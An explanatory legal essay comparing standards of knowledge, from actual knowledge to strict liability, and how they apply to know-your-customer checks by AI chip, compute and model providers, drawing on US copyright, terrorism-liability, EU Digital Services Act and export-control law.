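# Constructive knowledge standards for verifying the identity and intended use of AI customers

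## What counts as knowing something about a customer

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a person because a reasonable person in the same position would have had it, even if that person did not. It matters when a law holds a seller responsible for its customers. Most shops do not need to care who is buying, but a firm that sells something dangerous, or something a government wants to keep from certain buyers, often does. Lawmakers then have to decide how much the firm must have known before a court or regulator can punish it for a bad sale. Some laws apply only to a firm that knew the truth, while others also apply to one that suspected it, or that would have found out if it had acted as careful firms do.

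AI has brought this old question to a new group of sellers. A chip supplier makes or distributes the processors on which AI models run. A compute provider rents out processors that it keeps in data centres, a service that US rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A model provider sells access to a model, usually over the internet, without handing over the model itself. A reseller may stand between any of these firms and the customer, and may be the only party that has dealt with the customer directly. These sellers differ considerably in what they can observe. A chip supplier may not know where its goods are after delivery, while a model provider can in principle read what a customer types. To learn more, sellers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and, in fuller versions, who owns it and why it wants the service.

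The legal standards of knowledge can be roughly ranked from the hardest to prove down to liability that requires no proof of the seller's state of mind. Much of the American vocabulary comes from the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes. Under the Code, proof of a higher standard also satisfies a lower one, so proof of knowledge is enough for an offence that requires only recklessness. The ranking is rough because the standards differ in more than one way. The fact may have to seem certain or merely possible. The court may judge this from the seller's own view (a subjective test) or a reasonable person's (an objective one), and it may consider only the facts the seller had or also those it could have found.

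### Standards that depend on what the seller believed

Actual knowledge means awareness of a fact. The US Supreme Court took the phrase literally in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of his retirement plans over their investments. The managers argued that he had sued too late, because the deadline ran from his "actual knowledge" and they had disclosed the investments to him more than three years before he sued. He had visited the website with the disclosures many times, but testified that he did not remember reading them. The Court held unanimously that a person does not necessarily have actual knowledge of what he receives and does not read. The case concerned a filing deadline in pensions law, but by analogy, unread ownership papers in a customer's file would not in themselves prove that a compute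 provider knew who the owner was.

Knowledge is harder to establish for companies, which have no single mind to examine. The Export Law Blog, commenting on an export case against Amplifier Research, pointed out that the US export rules don't specify when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

Wilful blindness covers someone who believes that a fact probably exists and deliberately avoids confirming it. The best-known American authority is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Jewell drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat, and testified that he had not known the drugs were there. Some evidence suggested that he was lying. There was also evidence that he knew of the compartment and of facts that pointed to its contents, but had deliberately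 avoided finding out what was inside. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if his ignorance was real but deliberate, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things of which they are less than certain. It also expected drug traffickers to exploit any stricter definition of knowledge.

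Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented with three colleagues, objecting that the jury had been told nothing about probability. He wrote that a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to carry it home unopened, and is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. He also feared that jurors would convict Jewell for not searching the car when a reasonable man would have. The circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, addresses both objections. It requires jurors to find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact in question existed and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if he actually believed otherwise or was simply careless or foolish.

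The Supreme Court applied the doctrine of wilful blindness to patent law in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer that the French firm SEB had patented in the United States. The model it copied was sold in Hong Kong and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to search for patents but didn't tell him the fryer was a copy, and he found none. A lower court held Pentalpha liable for deliberately disregarding a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that test as not strict enough. It held that a wilfully blind defendant must subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha still lost under this stricter test, as the Court could see no reason for withholding the information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim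 of deniability.

Both parts of this test concern the defendant's own state of mind. A seller that should have suspected a problem but did not, through haste or stupidity, is not wilfully blind. Judges treat outward facts, such as the unmarked fryer, as evidence of what Pentalpha believed. A defendant who convinces the jury that it honestly believed the opposite is not liable. Kennedy, by now on the Supreme Court, dissented again. He argued that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and that judges who treat such a person as having knowledge have widened the statute.

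The high-probability standard does not require deliberate avoidance. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The Code gives no percentage for "high". US export controls have used a version of this standard since 1996, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog.

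Recklessness requires a smaller risk. The Code defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The test is mainly subjective because the seller must have seen the risk, but whether taking it was a gross departure is an objective question. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the state had prosecuted Billy Counterman for his messages to a singer under a purely objective test, which was whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment because the state had to show at least recklessness, meaning that Counterman was aware that others could see threats in his messages and sent them anyway.

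### Standards that depend on what a reasonable person would have thought

Under a lower standard, a seller can be liable without having suspected anything. In *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018), a UK Supreme Court case, prosecutors had charged two people with sending money abroad when they knew or had "reasonable cause to suspect" that it would or might serve terrorism. The defendants argued that they must actually have suspected it. The court disagreed, partly because Parliament had replaced "suspecting" in earlier versions of the statute with "having reasonable cause to suspect" in 1989. The prosecution therefore has to show that a reasonable person with the information available to the accused would have suspected terrorist use, not merely that such a person might have.

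The same phrase does not always cover people who suspect nothing. The court noted that a police power to arrest on reasonable suspicion assumes that the officer actually suspects. It also distinguished an older money-laundering offence, because nobody could act with the purpose that offence required without suspecting something.

Constructive knowledge in its full form includes facts that the seller never had. American lawyers distinguish "reason to know" from "should have known", as CLM's *Unfair Standard?* (2014) explains in discussing school districts' liability for abuse by teachers. "Reason to know" covers what a reasonable person would infer from facts already in hand, while "should have known" also covers what further investigation would have found. Under the narrower test, a school principal is not responsible for what a secret search of a teacher's desk would have revealed. The article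 sides with the school districts and warns that jurors who hear "should have known" without explanation tend to hold the school liable whatever it did. The same concern applies to any seller whose customer has done something terrible.

Regulators already apply constructive knowledge to AI sellers. The US Justice Department's data-security rule, which restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries and people connected with them, gives the example of a company that licenses a chatbot to such people. The rule prohibits the deal even though the licence gives them no express access to the training data, because the company "knew or should have known" that they could use the chatbot to obtain it. Here the company has to understand its own product, which is much easier than knowing a customer's intentions.

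Laws define "knowledge" differently. In *Notice; knowledge*, Maine's enactment of part of the Uniform Commercial Code, "knowledge" means actual knowledge, and a separate term, "notice", also covers reason to know. The US Treasury's rules on outbound investment, which cover some investments in foreign AI, define "knowledge" more broadly. Their definition, *Knowledge* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and reason to know. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024) add that investors who skip a reasonable and diligent inquiry may be held responsible for what they would have learned from it.

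Under strict liability, the prosecution must prove that the forbidden event happened, but not what the seller knew or intended. Courts are reluctant to interpret criminal statutes as imposing strict liability. The UK Supreme Court recalled the case of Miss Sweet, who let out a house where the tenants took drugs without her knowledge. That case produced the classic statement of the presumption that Parliament does not intend to criminalise people who are in no way to blame. A legislature can also stop just short of strict liability by reversing the burden of proof. In the UK's offence of laundering terrorist property, the accused has to prove that he neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect what he was handling.

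### Checking, liability and triggers

Arguments about KYC often conflate a duty to check, liability for what one knows, and the knowledge that triggers a duty to report or refuse. The Justice Department's data-security rule contains an example of each.

Firms that enter certain restricted transactions must have procedures to verify and log who the parties are, who owns them and what the data is for, even when nobody suspects anything. A firm that skips this breaks the rule even if its customer is blameless. Liability for a prohibited transaction, by contrast, depends on knowledge, which the rule defines to include what a person reasonably should have known. Warner Norcross + Judd's *Avoid the October Surprise* tells clients that this definition makes it imperative to investigate ownership and management. The liability standard can thus lead firms to make checks that the rule does not expressly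 require. Separately, a firm that receives and rejects an offer involving a prohibited sale of data must report it within 14 days.

A single law can set different standards of knowledge. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, reasonable cause to suspect is enough for the funding offence, but one of the Act's duties to tell the police applies only to someone who actually believes or suspects that another person has committed an offence. For firms in the regulated sector, including banks, an objective test can also trigger a duty to report.

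### Identity and intended use

A customer's identity is a present fact that documents can establish. These include a passport, an entry in a company register, and shareholding records that lead to the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, whatever name is on the account. Documents can be forged, but a diligent checker can still find out the true identity. Intended use, by contrast, is a prediction about what the customer will do. A customer may lie about its plans, or state them honestly and change them a month later, and the same model access will serve either plan.

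Lawmakers deal with future events by writing likelihood into the test. The British funding offence covers money that "will or may" serve terrorism. The Treasury definition covers future circumstances that are substantially certain or highly probable, but its "reason to know" part mentions only the existence of a fact. On a literal reading, an investor can have reason to know who owns a company today but not what the company will do next year, unless a plan already exists.

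A model provider has one advantage here, which is that it may be able to observe how the customer uses the model instead of predicting it. Its knowledge on the day of sale may therefore matter less than what it sees in the following weeks.

### One new customer, seven standards

Suppose a model provider receives an order through a reseller. The customer is a company that registered three weeks ago. It wants a large block of model access, gives "software testing" as its purpose and declines to name its owners. An employee sees all this and approves the order. The customer then uses the model to break into other firms' networks. Whether the provider "knew" of that use when it made the sale depends on which standard of knowledge applies.

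| Standard | What the authorities must prove | Test | Did the provider "know"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The provider was aware of the planned break-ins | Subjective | No |
| Wilful blindness | It believed them highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out | Subjective | No, unless it did something like telling the reseller to stop passing on ownership details |
| High probability | It was aware that they were highly probable | Subjective | Probably not |
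| Recklessness | It saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | Mainly subjective | Possibly, if the employee saw the danger |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | A reasonable person with the same information would have suspected misuse | Objective | Arguably yes |
| Constructive knowledge ("should have known") | Reasonable inquiry would have revealed the plan | Objective | Only if the inquiry would have worked |
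| Strict liability | The break-ins happened | None | Irrelevant; the provider is liable |

The facts don't meet the high-probability standard because each oddity has an innocent explanation. New companies buy software services all the time, some founders keep their investors private, and people do use models to test software. Together the oddities are suspicious, but they mainly suggest that the customer is hiding its owners. They are much weaker evidence of break-ins, and a good defence lawyer would argue this even under the reasonable-grounds standard.

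Although constructive knowledge is one of the lowest standards, a provider could have reasonable suspicion without having constructive knowledge. If the provider had asked and the customer had replied with a plausible testing plan, the provider would have learned nothing about the break-ins. The question of the owners is easier because a careful provider would have insisted on their names. If one of them was on a government blacklist, the provider should have known.

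Small changes in the facts would change the result. If software had approved the order without an employee reviewing it, the provider would not have been reckless, since nobody would have consciously disregarded anything. If the reseller had not told the provider about the customer's refusal, the provider would have had less reason to suspect anyone, and the authorities would have to argue that a careful provider would have asked the reseller. A duty to check would make most of these questions irrelevant. If the law required the provider to identify beneficial owners before opening an account, the provider would have broken the law on the day it filled the order, even if the customer had only ever tested software.

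## Laws that require proof of actual awareness

Online intermediaries, the firms that carry or store other people's material, mostly have no duty to check of the kind that would have made the provider in that example liable. US copyright law, US law on aiding terrorism and the EU's Digital Services Act do not require a provider to look for wrongdoing among its users. It is liable only for wrongdoing it knows about, and in some US cases not even for that. Like these intermediaries, AI companies sell a general-purpose service to large numbers of strangers, so where no special statute applies, a court would probably start from these precedents.

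### Copyright's safe harbour

The best-known rule of this kind is section 512(c) of title 17 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It is a safe harbour, meaning that it protects firms that store material for users, such as video sites, from liability when users upload things they have no right to share, provided the firms have taken specified steps. The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes it as an exchange in which the firm avoids monetary liability and in return cooperates with copyright owners.

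A host loses the protection if it actually knows that an item infringes copyright, or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red flag" knowledge), and fails to remove the item promptly. It also loses the protection if it ignores a proper takedown notice from the owner. The host must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and must not profit directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. But under section 512(m) it does not have to monitor its service or search for signs of infringement.

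In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), the Second Circuit mainly considered how much a host has to overlook before it has ignored a red flag. Viacom, the English Premier League and other rights holders sued over about 79,000 clips that appeared on YouTube between 2005 and 2008. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of its streams contained copyrighted material. The rights holders argued that general awareness on this scale was a red flag, and that if the red-flag test required knowledge of particular clips, it would add nothing to the test of actual knowledge.

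The court disagreed. A host can promptly remove a clip only if it knows which one, so both tests must concern specific items. Actual knowledge is subjective, while the red-flag test is partly objective. A host meets the red-flag test if it was aware of facts that would have made a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. This is close to the "reason to know" standard and narrower than "should have known".

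YouTube did not win outright, because its founders had discussed particular clips in writing. Jawed Karim had listed well-known television shows that were still on the site and described such content as "blatantly illegal". When another founder worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle, Steve Chen replied that they should keep it up until CNN's lawyers sent a letter. The court held that a jury could infer from such messages that YouTube knew of specific infringements, and sent the case back to determine whether any of those clips were part of the lawsuit. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013.

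### When knowledge is not enough

A safe harbour helps a firm only if it would otherwise be liable, and companies that sell internet access now face little risk of that. The US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned a provider with about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor, which traced illegal file-sharing to particular internet connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and could cut them off after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified.

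A jury awarded Sony $1 billion. The appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages but upheld Cox's contributory liability (liability for helping someone else infringe) because Cox had kept supplying customers it knew were infringing.

The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and reversed in March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them. He wrote that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Thomas relied partly on the Court's 1984 decision about Sony's Betamax video recorder, which found no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller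 liable merely for "constructive knowledge" that buyers might make illegal copies. Cox was not liable even though it had much more than constructive knowledge, since the notices identified individual accounts.

Sony objected that Congress was unlikely to have created a safe harbour for providers that already faced no liability. Thomas answered that the 1998 Act only creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

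Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could without liability sell a connection to a man who walks into the shop and says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted infringement under ordinary common law, which sometimes lets a court infer intent from near-certainty about the consequences. Cox was not liable under that approach because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be anyone in a household or any of the thousands of customers of a smaller internet company that bought its access from Cox.

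Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) tells clients that the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions that had accepted liability based on knowledge. The ruling's reach outside copyright is less clear. Crouch's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that the copyright statute, unlike patent law, has no particular framework for contributory infringement. The justices were therefore deciding how far to extend a judge-made doctrine. A court has to apply the words "knows" or "should have known" when a legislature has written them into a statute.

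### Helping terrorists by doing nothing

*Cox* followed an earlier decision about much worse conduct by users. On 1 January 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a 2016 US statute that lets victims claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and the family alleged that the companies knew this and had done too little about it.

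The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman who kept the books for her burglar partner was held liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. *Halberstam* requires that the person helped committed a wrongful act that caused injury. The defendant must also have been generally aware of its role in an illegal activity, and must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. Courts weigh knowledge and the amount of help together, so a defendant who gave less help must have had a guiltier state of mind. Thomas, writing for the Court here too, summarised the test as whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong so as to help it succeed.

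The family had adequately alleged general awareness, since the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities. The claim failed because the family had not adequately alleged assistance. ISIS had opened accounts like everyone else, and the recommendation algorithms had matched its videos to interested viewers as they did with other content, such as cooking shows. Nobody alleged that Masharipov had used the platforms or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. The remaining allegation was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS, and inaction rarely creates liability unless there is a separate duty to act. The family identified no duty requiring communications companies to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service for illegal ends. The family's theory would also have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere.

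The Court left open the possibility that a firm might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group would amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. Thomas cited a 1943 case about a distributor that mailed far more morphine than normal. Jackson added that the decision was narrow because it rested on the allegations in one complaint, with no factual record. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that the Court resolved a companion case on the same ground. The Court therefore did not decide whether Section 230, a statute that shields websites from many claims over users' content, covers targeted recommendations.

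### What a model provider would answer for

Suppose the victims of the break-ins in the earlier example sue the model provider for aiding and abetting, and no statute required the provider to check its customers. Every large provider knows that some customers use its models for hacking, but after *Taamneh* that knowledge is plainly not enough for liability. The employee's doubts about a three-week-old company with secret owners would probably not be enough either, because the provider sold the company the same service as everyone else, and its failure to insist on the owners' names was inaction.

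The provider's position gets weaker once the customer starts using the model. Cox could not tell who was using a connection and had no direct control over what they did with it. A model provider can usually link each request to an account, and may be able to read the request and refuse it. If its staff saw the break-ins under way and left the account open, it would have the specific knowledge that Sotomayor found missing in *Cox*. The help also differs in kind, because Twitter displayed videos that ISIS had made, whereas a model may write the attack code itself. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might also count as a dangerous product under the exception in *Taamneh*. The provider's lawyers would answer that the model responds to all its customers in the same way, much as the recommendation algorithms in *Taamneh* treated all users. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins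 In ISP Copyright Liability* says only that *Cox* has "potential implications" for generative AI services, which seems about right.

A duty to check would not automatically change the outcome of such a lawsuit. The Court said in *Taamneh* that even if the platforms had a duty to remove ISIS, breaching it would not have turned their distant inaction into knowing and substantial assistance. A legislature that wants providers to check customers therefore cannot count on aiding-and-abetting law to enforce the duty, and needs to set a penalty for skipping the check.

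### Identity checks beside an actual-knowledge rule

The EU's Digital Services Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), combines a duty to check identity with a rule based on knowledge. According to European Sources Online, it has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024.

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts, which store information at a user's request. A host is not liable for illegal content or activity if it has no actual knowledge of it, or if it acts promptly once it knows. For claims for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host could therefore be protected from prosecution but still have to compensate a victim. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor users or actively look for illegal activity.

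Article 30 adds an identity duty for online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. Before a trader can use the service, the marketplace must collect identifying information and the trader's self-certification that it will offer only lawful products or services. The marketplace must then make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It can use free official databases or ask the trader for supporting documents. The trader is liable for the accuracy of what it provides.

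These articles are compatible because, as in the US data-security rule, the duty to check is separate from liability for what the firm knows. A marketplace that has a complete file on a trader but doesn't know the trader sells counterfeits has complied with Article 30 and keeps its protection under Article 6. Checking identity is also a limited task that a firm can mostly finish before the account opens, while monitoring for illegal sales is continuous. Article 30 requires little more on intended use than the trader's promise to obey the law.

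None of this obliges an AI company to identify the people who buy access to its models, since Article 30 covers traders who sell through a marketplace. Article 6 may not protect a model provider, because it applies to information that a user supplies. That description fits the files a customer keeps on a rented server better than it fits text that a model has generated. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* adds that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a provider loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the content.

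### The case for not having to look

Defenders of actual-knowledge rules start from the principle that people usually do not have to police strangers. The Court observed in *Taamneh* that if any assistance counted as aiding and abetting, ordinary merchants could be liable for any misuse of their goods, and mail carriers could be liable for the letters they deliver.

Protecting free speech is another reason to require actual awareness. A host that is liable for whatever it should have found has a motive to delete anything doubtful, because it is seldom liable for removing lawful material. Cutting off internet access is even less targeted, since one connection may serve a whole coffee shop or college dormitory. An AI provider under the same pressure might turn away security researchers, whose requests can look much like an attacker's.

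Looking for wrongdoing also means reading what customers write, which can intrude on their privacy. A passage on voluntary codes of conduct in the Digital Services Act warns against both harm to privacy and general monitoring obligations. The concern is at least as strong for AI customers, who put confidential code and medical questions into models. It is a much weaker objection to asking for a customer's name.

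A rule based on specific knowledge also has a practical advantage, because it tells a firm exactly what to remove. Two policy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the R Street Institute, argued that a looser red-flag standard would gut the safe harbour and destroy the cooperation between rights holders and hosts that Congress had wanted. Their argument appears in the R Street Institute's *Section 512 of Title 17, a Report of the Register of Copyrights*. At a 2016 roundtable recorded in *Applicable Legal Standards* (2016), Kerry Sheehan of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that Congress had explicitly rejected a duty to monitor. The practical argument transfers less well to AI. Notice and takedown works because a pirated film stays online until someone complains, but the damage from a network break-in may be done before anyone complains.

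The main objection to these rules is that they reward firms for not looking. In the YouTube case, the most damaging evidence came from founders who had looked at particular clips and written down what they thought. There would have been less evidence against them if they had never looked. Sotomayor made a similar point about *Cox*, which she argued leaves the company free to abandon its whole system of warnings and suspensions. The EU has tried to reduce the problem. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a provider does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith, though it still has to act on what it finds.

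The doctrine of wilful blindness, usually cited as the way to catch the worst offenders, has limits. In *Viacom*, the Second Circuit held that a host that deliberately avoids confirming a specific infringement can count as knowing about it. But because of section 512(m), the court could not treat a mere failure to monitor as wilful blindness. The doctrine is also much less useful in contributory copyright cases since *Cox*, because wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, and knowledge alone no longer makes a provider liable in those cases.

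When liability depends on knowledge, a model provider that switched off its misuse alerts just after they began to flag a customer would face a serious risk of liability, but a provider that had never installed alerts because they cost money and no law required them probably would not.

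## How export controls infer knowledge from warning signs

US export controls, like the copyright safe harbour, generally do not require a business to look for wrongdoing. But an exporter that sees something suspicious is expected to investigate before it ships, whereas a video site can leave a clip up until the infringement is obvious.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Some rules apply regardless of what the exporter knew. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and a firm that ships to one of them without the necessary licence breaks the rules even if it did not know who the recipient was. Other rules depend on the exporter's knowledge.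 A firm needs a licence to export even an ordinary item if it knows that the item will help someone make chemical weapons. General Prohibition Ten forbids almost any dealing with an item by someone who knows that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The EAR have one definition of knowledge, which applies everywhere except in the rules on foreign boycotts. It treats "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of a single term, so a provision about exporters with "reason to know" applies the same test as one about exporters who "know". This is easy to misread because "reason to know" is ordinarily an objective test, and the Treasury rule on outbound investment lists it separately from awareness of a high probability.

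Positive knowledge means knowing that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. This is actual knowledge, with some allowance for uncertainty about the future.

An exporter also has knowledge if it has "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur. The regulations set no numerical threshold for "high". The test includes future events, so it can cover a customer's intended use as well as its identity. An exporter that realises its sensors will very probably end up in a missile has knowledge of that use before anyone has built the missile. The word "awareness" makes the test subjective, so someone at the firm must have realised how likely the circumstance was. It is not enough that a more careful exporter would have realised it.

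Exporters seldom admit to such awareness, so the definition lets officials infer it from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts he knew or wilfully avoided learning facts. In *Global-Tech*, the patent case about the deep fryer, the plaintiff had to prove deliberate avoidance. Under the EAR, deliberate avoidance is only one kind of evidence, and BIS can instead show that the exporter had the facts and ignored them. The EAR also omit the *Model Penal Code*'s exception for a person who actually believes that the fact does not exist. An exporter that saw a high probability of diversion (the rerouting of goods to a forbidden user or use) but persuaded itself that none would occur therefore has no express defence.

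This standard lies between actual and constructive knowledge. BIS does not have to prove that the exporter was sure, but it does have to prove some awareness, so the standard does not cover an exporter that carelessly missed an obvious clue.

In practice, the gap between the export control standard and constructive knowledge depends on how readily officials infer awareness. Carlson and Huneke note in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* that the US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same standard since 1988. In a 2011 Second Circuit case, the defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that privatisations in such countries were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly before, and he had put shell companies between himself and the partner. These facts were enough to show awareness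 of a high probability of bribery, although none of them is direct evidence of a bribe.

### From a red flag to a decision

BIS sets out the procedure it expects exporters to follow when they encounter red flags, which are circumstances that should cause reasonable suspicion, in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. Despite its name, the guidance has little to do with checking identity documents.

The exporter first decides whether the transaction has any warning signs. In some of BIS's examples, the goods do not suit the buyer, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers or a customer wants 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. In others, the customer has little or no business background, offers cash for something that buyers normally finance, declines routine installation, or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. More recent entries, written with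 the chip industry in mind, include a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, and an order from a distributor when the exporter cannot tell who will end up with the equipment. By late 2025 the list, which BIS warns is not complete, had 29 entries, including one on AI training services and one on customers with blacklisted owners.

If there are no red flags, the exporter can take the customer's word. It has no duty to inquire, verify or "go behind" what the customer says unless a specific rule requires it. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination. It then looks again at everything it has learned and decides whether the red flag can be explained or justified. If so, the sale can go ahead. If the exporter is still worried, it should either drop the sale or send BIS all the relevant information,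 for example in a licence application, and wait.

An exporter that ships despite an unexplained red flag runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'". The wording is hedged because BIS describes a duty to inquire but also states that the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations. Skipping the inquiry therefore does not seem to be a violation in itself. It matters mainly as evidence, because shipping anyway after seeing a red flag strongly suggests that the exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew.

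The evidence may still fall short, because reasonable suspicion is a much lower threshold than high probability. Suppose the three-week-old company from the earlier example had ordered chips for shipment abroad. Its lack of a business history and its unclear ownership are both red flags, and an exporter that filled the order without asking about them would have disregarded both. But BIS would still have to show that the exporter realised a forbidden buyer or use was highly probable, and secrecy alone does not prove that. The case would be stronger if the exporter had asked and received evasive answers, because each one makes an innocent explanation less likely.

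Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to fill this gap with its own publications. Between June 2022 and December 2023, US agencies issued at least seven alerts and notices about evasion, most of which listed red flags, so an exporter would struggle to claim that it did not understand the signs. Carlson and Huneke conclude that an exporter facing such red flags can ship safely only if its due diligence establishes "actual knowledge" that evasion will not happen. This is stricter than the guidance, which requires the exporter to have an explanation for the red flag, and few sellers could prove that a customer will not evade the controls.

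BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind". A firm must not cut off information that reaches it in the normal course of business, for example by having its sales staff ask customers not to discuss how they will use the product. Such a policy does not protect the firm from liability, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. The warning concerns information that would have reached the firm without its asking. By the same logic, a model provider that told its sales staff to avoid the subject of customers' plans would be self-blinding, but a provider whose sign-up page had never asked about those plans probably would not be.

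### Whose knowledge counts

A firm can be liable for ignoring red flags that its compliance staff never saw. BIS warns that it can treat an employee's knowledge as the firm's own. It advises firms to make sure that information about transactions reaches responsible senior officials, and says that failing to do so could itself count as self-blinding.

The Amplifier Research case shows how harsh inferring knowledge can be on a company. Timothy Gormley, the firm's export manager, put fake licence numbers on export documents and lied to colleagues about having licences. A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. BIS also charged the company with acting with knowledge, and settled for a suspended fine of $500,000 and an audit. Export Law Blog objected that a company should not count as knowing what a rogue employee has hidden from it, unless senior managers ignored red flags about him. A reader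 replied that the firm had never audited Gormley's work, which might amount to wilful avoidance.

The blog's objection is persuasive when an employee is deceiving the firm. But as a general rule, it would let senior managers keep a company ignorant by leaving all customer contact to junior staff.

### The attempt to adopt an objective test

In October 2004, BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* proposed replacing the test of what the exporter realised with an objective one. An exporter would have had knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not. This would also have lowered the required probability from "high" to anything over half.

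The proposal would have increased the number of listed red flags from 12 to 23. The new ones included a customer spelling its name differently for different shipments and a customer lacking suitable facilities for the items it orders. BIS also planned to delete the statement that its guidance does not change or interpret the regulations. The proposal would have made a policy of self-blinding evidence of knowledge, whereas the existing guidance treats it as an aggravating factor.

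BIS intended its proposed test to take account of a seller's position. A manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment to an industry it knew well would have had to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. A freight forwarder might have had to notice a delivery address that didn't fit the order, even if an exporter could be excused for missing it. Without a red flag, companies would still have had no duty to investigate. Even the proposed test was therefore closer to the ordinary meaning of "reason to know" than to the full "should have known" standard.

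In return, BIS offered a safe harbour. To qualify, an exporter had to obtain any licence that the item or destination required, screen the parties against government lists and resolve any red flags. Before shipping, it also had to report the red flags to BIS and explain how it had resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days, though it might answer that it needed more time. The exporter was protected if BIS agreed that it had resolved the red flags or said it would not respond. The protection did not cover an exporter that actually realised the problem was more likely than not.

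BIS insisted that the new definition would not increase exporters' responsibilities. It argued that people understand "more likely than not" better than "high probability", and that companies with strong compliance programmes already refuse a sale when they think a problem is more likely than not. It also argued that the choice of phrase would rarely affect a decision, because an exporter with facts that suggest a forbidden use applies for a licence or gives up the sale, and an exporter without such facts needs no licence under either definition.

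These arguments are weak. An exporter that sees a 60 per cent chance that its customer will pass the goods to a missile programme would have had knowledge under the proposal, but probably does not under the existing rule. A careful firm would refuse the sale anyway, but that does not affect the liability of a firm that goes ahead. BIS's claim about decisions also leaves out the exporter that has asked about a red flag and received a half-convincing answer, and the guidance exists for exporters like this.

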